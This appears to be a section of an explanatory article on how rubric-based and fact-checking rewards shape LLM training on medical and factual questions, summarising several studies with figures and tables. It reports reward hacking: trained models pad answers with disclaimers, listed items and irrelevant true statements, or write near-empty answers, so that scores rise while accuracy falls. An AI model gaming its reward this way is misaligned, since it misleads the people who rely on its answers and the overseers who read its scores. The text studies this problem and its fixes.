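Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that training neglected accuracy because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria that an answer met by including something had 90.2% of the weight, while those it met by avoiding errors or other faults had 8.6%, including 3.6% for checks that the answer was correct.

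The results of training reflected these weights. The share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, are easy to add to almost any medical answer, and they improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The rubrics did protect some facts. About half of the weight was on specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and the share of these that answers included rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. The model therefore stated more of the listed facts, but it also made more false claims that no criterion covered. The paracetamol rubric has the same gap, because an author can list the facts an answer needs but can't list every false claim it might make. An answer that gave the correct limit and then claimed that paracetamol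 is safe with any amount of alcohol would lose no points.

This explanation rests on correlations, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes it. According to the paper, the main fault is adding up the criteria, which lets a model offset missing the crucial one by meeting several easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then tested it on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The model's score on the kind of detailed rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

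The researchers then kept the wording of the training criteria but grouped them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone was not the problem.

Adding up the criteria therefore explains perhaps a third of the loss, and even the best alternative to adding them up left the model far below its original 54.1. The two explanations are also related, because the easiest points in these rubrics are for including something, so a model that makes up for a missed diagnosis will usually do it by writing more.

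### Adding accuracy to the list

Using the same medical data, Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every claim to be correct and the other requiring every part of the answer to be necessary. The new criteria barely helped, and giving more weight to the existing criteria about faults didn't help much either.

They had more success with a method that checks each sentence. An LLM judge decides whether a sentence is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to meeting the rubric, with less credit for sentences that repeat one another. The share of sentences that pass both tests is the answer's precision, P. The share of the rubric it meets, by weight, is its recall, R. In its simplest form, the reward is:

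reward = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose eight of an answer's ten sentences pass, and the answer meets half of the rubric. An ordinary rubric reward is 0.50, and the new reward is 0.62. If the model adds ten more sentences, of which only two pass, and the answer now meets 60% of the rubric, the ordinary reward rises to 0.60. The new reward falls to 0.55 because precision has dropped from 80% to 50%.

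The table compares the results on medical questions, using ratings from 1 to 7 by GPT-5.4 without the rubric.

| Training reward | Correctness | Completeness | Concision | Safety | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.90 | 4.83 | 5.58 | 5.46 | – |
| Rubric | 3.77 | 5.34 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with two added criteria | 3.76 | 5.64 | 1.85 | 5.11 | 4.3% |
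| Rubric and sentence checks | 4.81 | 5.73 | 4.49 | 6.06 | 68.0% |

The added accuracy criterion probably failed because it was one yes-or-no item in a list of about 26. A long answer loses that point with its first error, so more errors do not reduce the reward further. With sentence checks, every false sentence lowers the reward. Even so, sentence checks only brought correctness back to roughly where it had started, and the gains were in completeness and safety.

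### Rewarding checked facts

Other researchers reward accuracy directly, without a rubric. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used an automatic checker called VeriScore. A language model extracts the answer's verifiable claims, the system searches Google for evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training on many thousands of answers, so the team built a version that takes less than five seconds.

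If the checker finds T claims and evidence supports F of them, the full reward is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × h

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. In the third, h is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set λ or μ to zero to see what each term contributed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

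| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and helpfulness | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding accuracy alone halved the number of unsupported claims but made the answers less helpful. Adding a reward for detail made them even less helpful, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed most of these problems with little loss of accuracy. However, the final evaluation used VeriScore, the same checker used in training,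 and no people checked the answers, so some of the improvement may reflect what VeriScore tends to accept.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against passages retrieved from web pages collected for each question. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence therefore doesn't increase the reward, whereas in a claim-by-claim score it can offset a false one.

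Training Qwen3-8B this way cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped wrong claims. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, barely changed (54.7 before, 53.9 after), while a claim-by-claim reward lowered it to 42.2.

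The drawback was that the model answered fewer questions. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions where it could say "I don't know", it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. This is better for someone asking about medicines, though perhaps not for someone who wants a best guess. When the model had to guess, it did as well as before, so it had not lost the facts. When the penalty for moving away from the base policy was too weak, the model earned the reward by writing very short answers that said little.

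The same experiment also used a general LLM judge's scores for overall quality, from 0 to 10, as a reward. Training on these scores raised the share of false claims in long answers to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. A single overall score from either people or a language model can therefore give too little weight to accuracy, and a separate accuracy check can partly correct this.

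### When explicit criteria help

Rubrics and fact checks miss different errors. A rubric can detect that an answer leaves out the warning about cold remedies, but not that it adds a false claim nobody anticipated. A fact check can catch the false claim but not the missing warning. It may also pass an answer that misleads with true statements, and if it looks only for contradictions, it will pass a false claim when none of the retrieved pages mention the subject. Scoring both coverage and individual sentences, as Ryu and colleagues do, catches some of the errors that either method would miss alone.

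Explicit criteria work best when a short list covers most of what makes an answer good, and when meeting the list requires doing the task well. If a medicine has a known limit, a criterion that states the number protects accuracy better than a hurried rater does. Criteria work less well when a model can meet many of them by mentioning things. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding the name of a listed item to a medical answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. After rubric training, scores on separate criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the paper does not explain.

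Scores on a rubric can't show a developer what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the rubric score rose steadily, and the loss of accuracy and concision appeared only when judges compared the answers without the rubric. Overall preferences are a poor guide to how much each quality should count, but they can reveal that training has damaged a quality the rubric omits.
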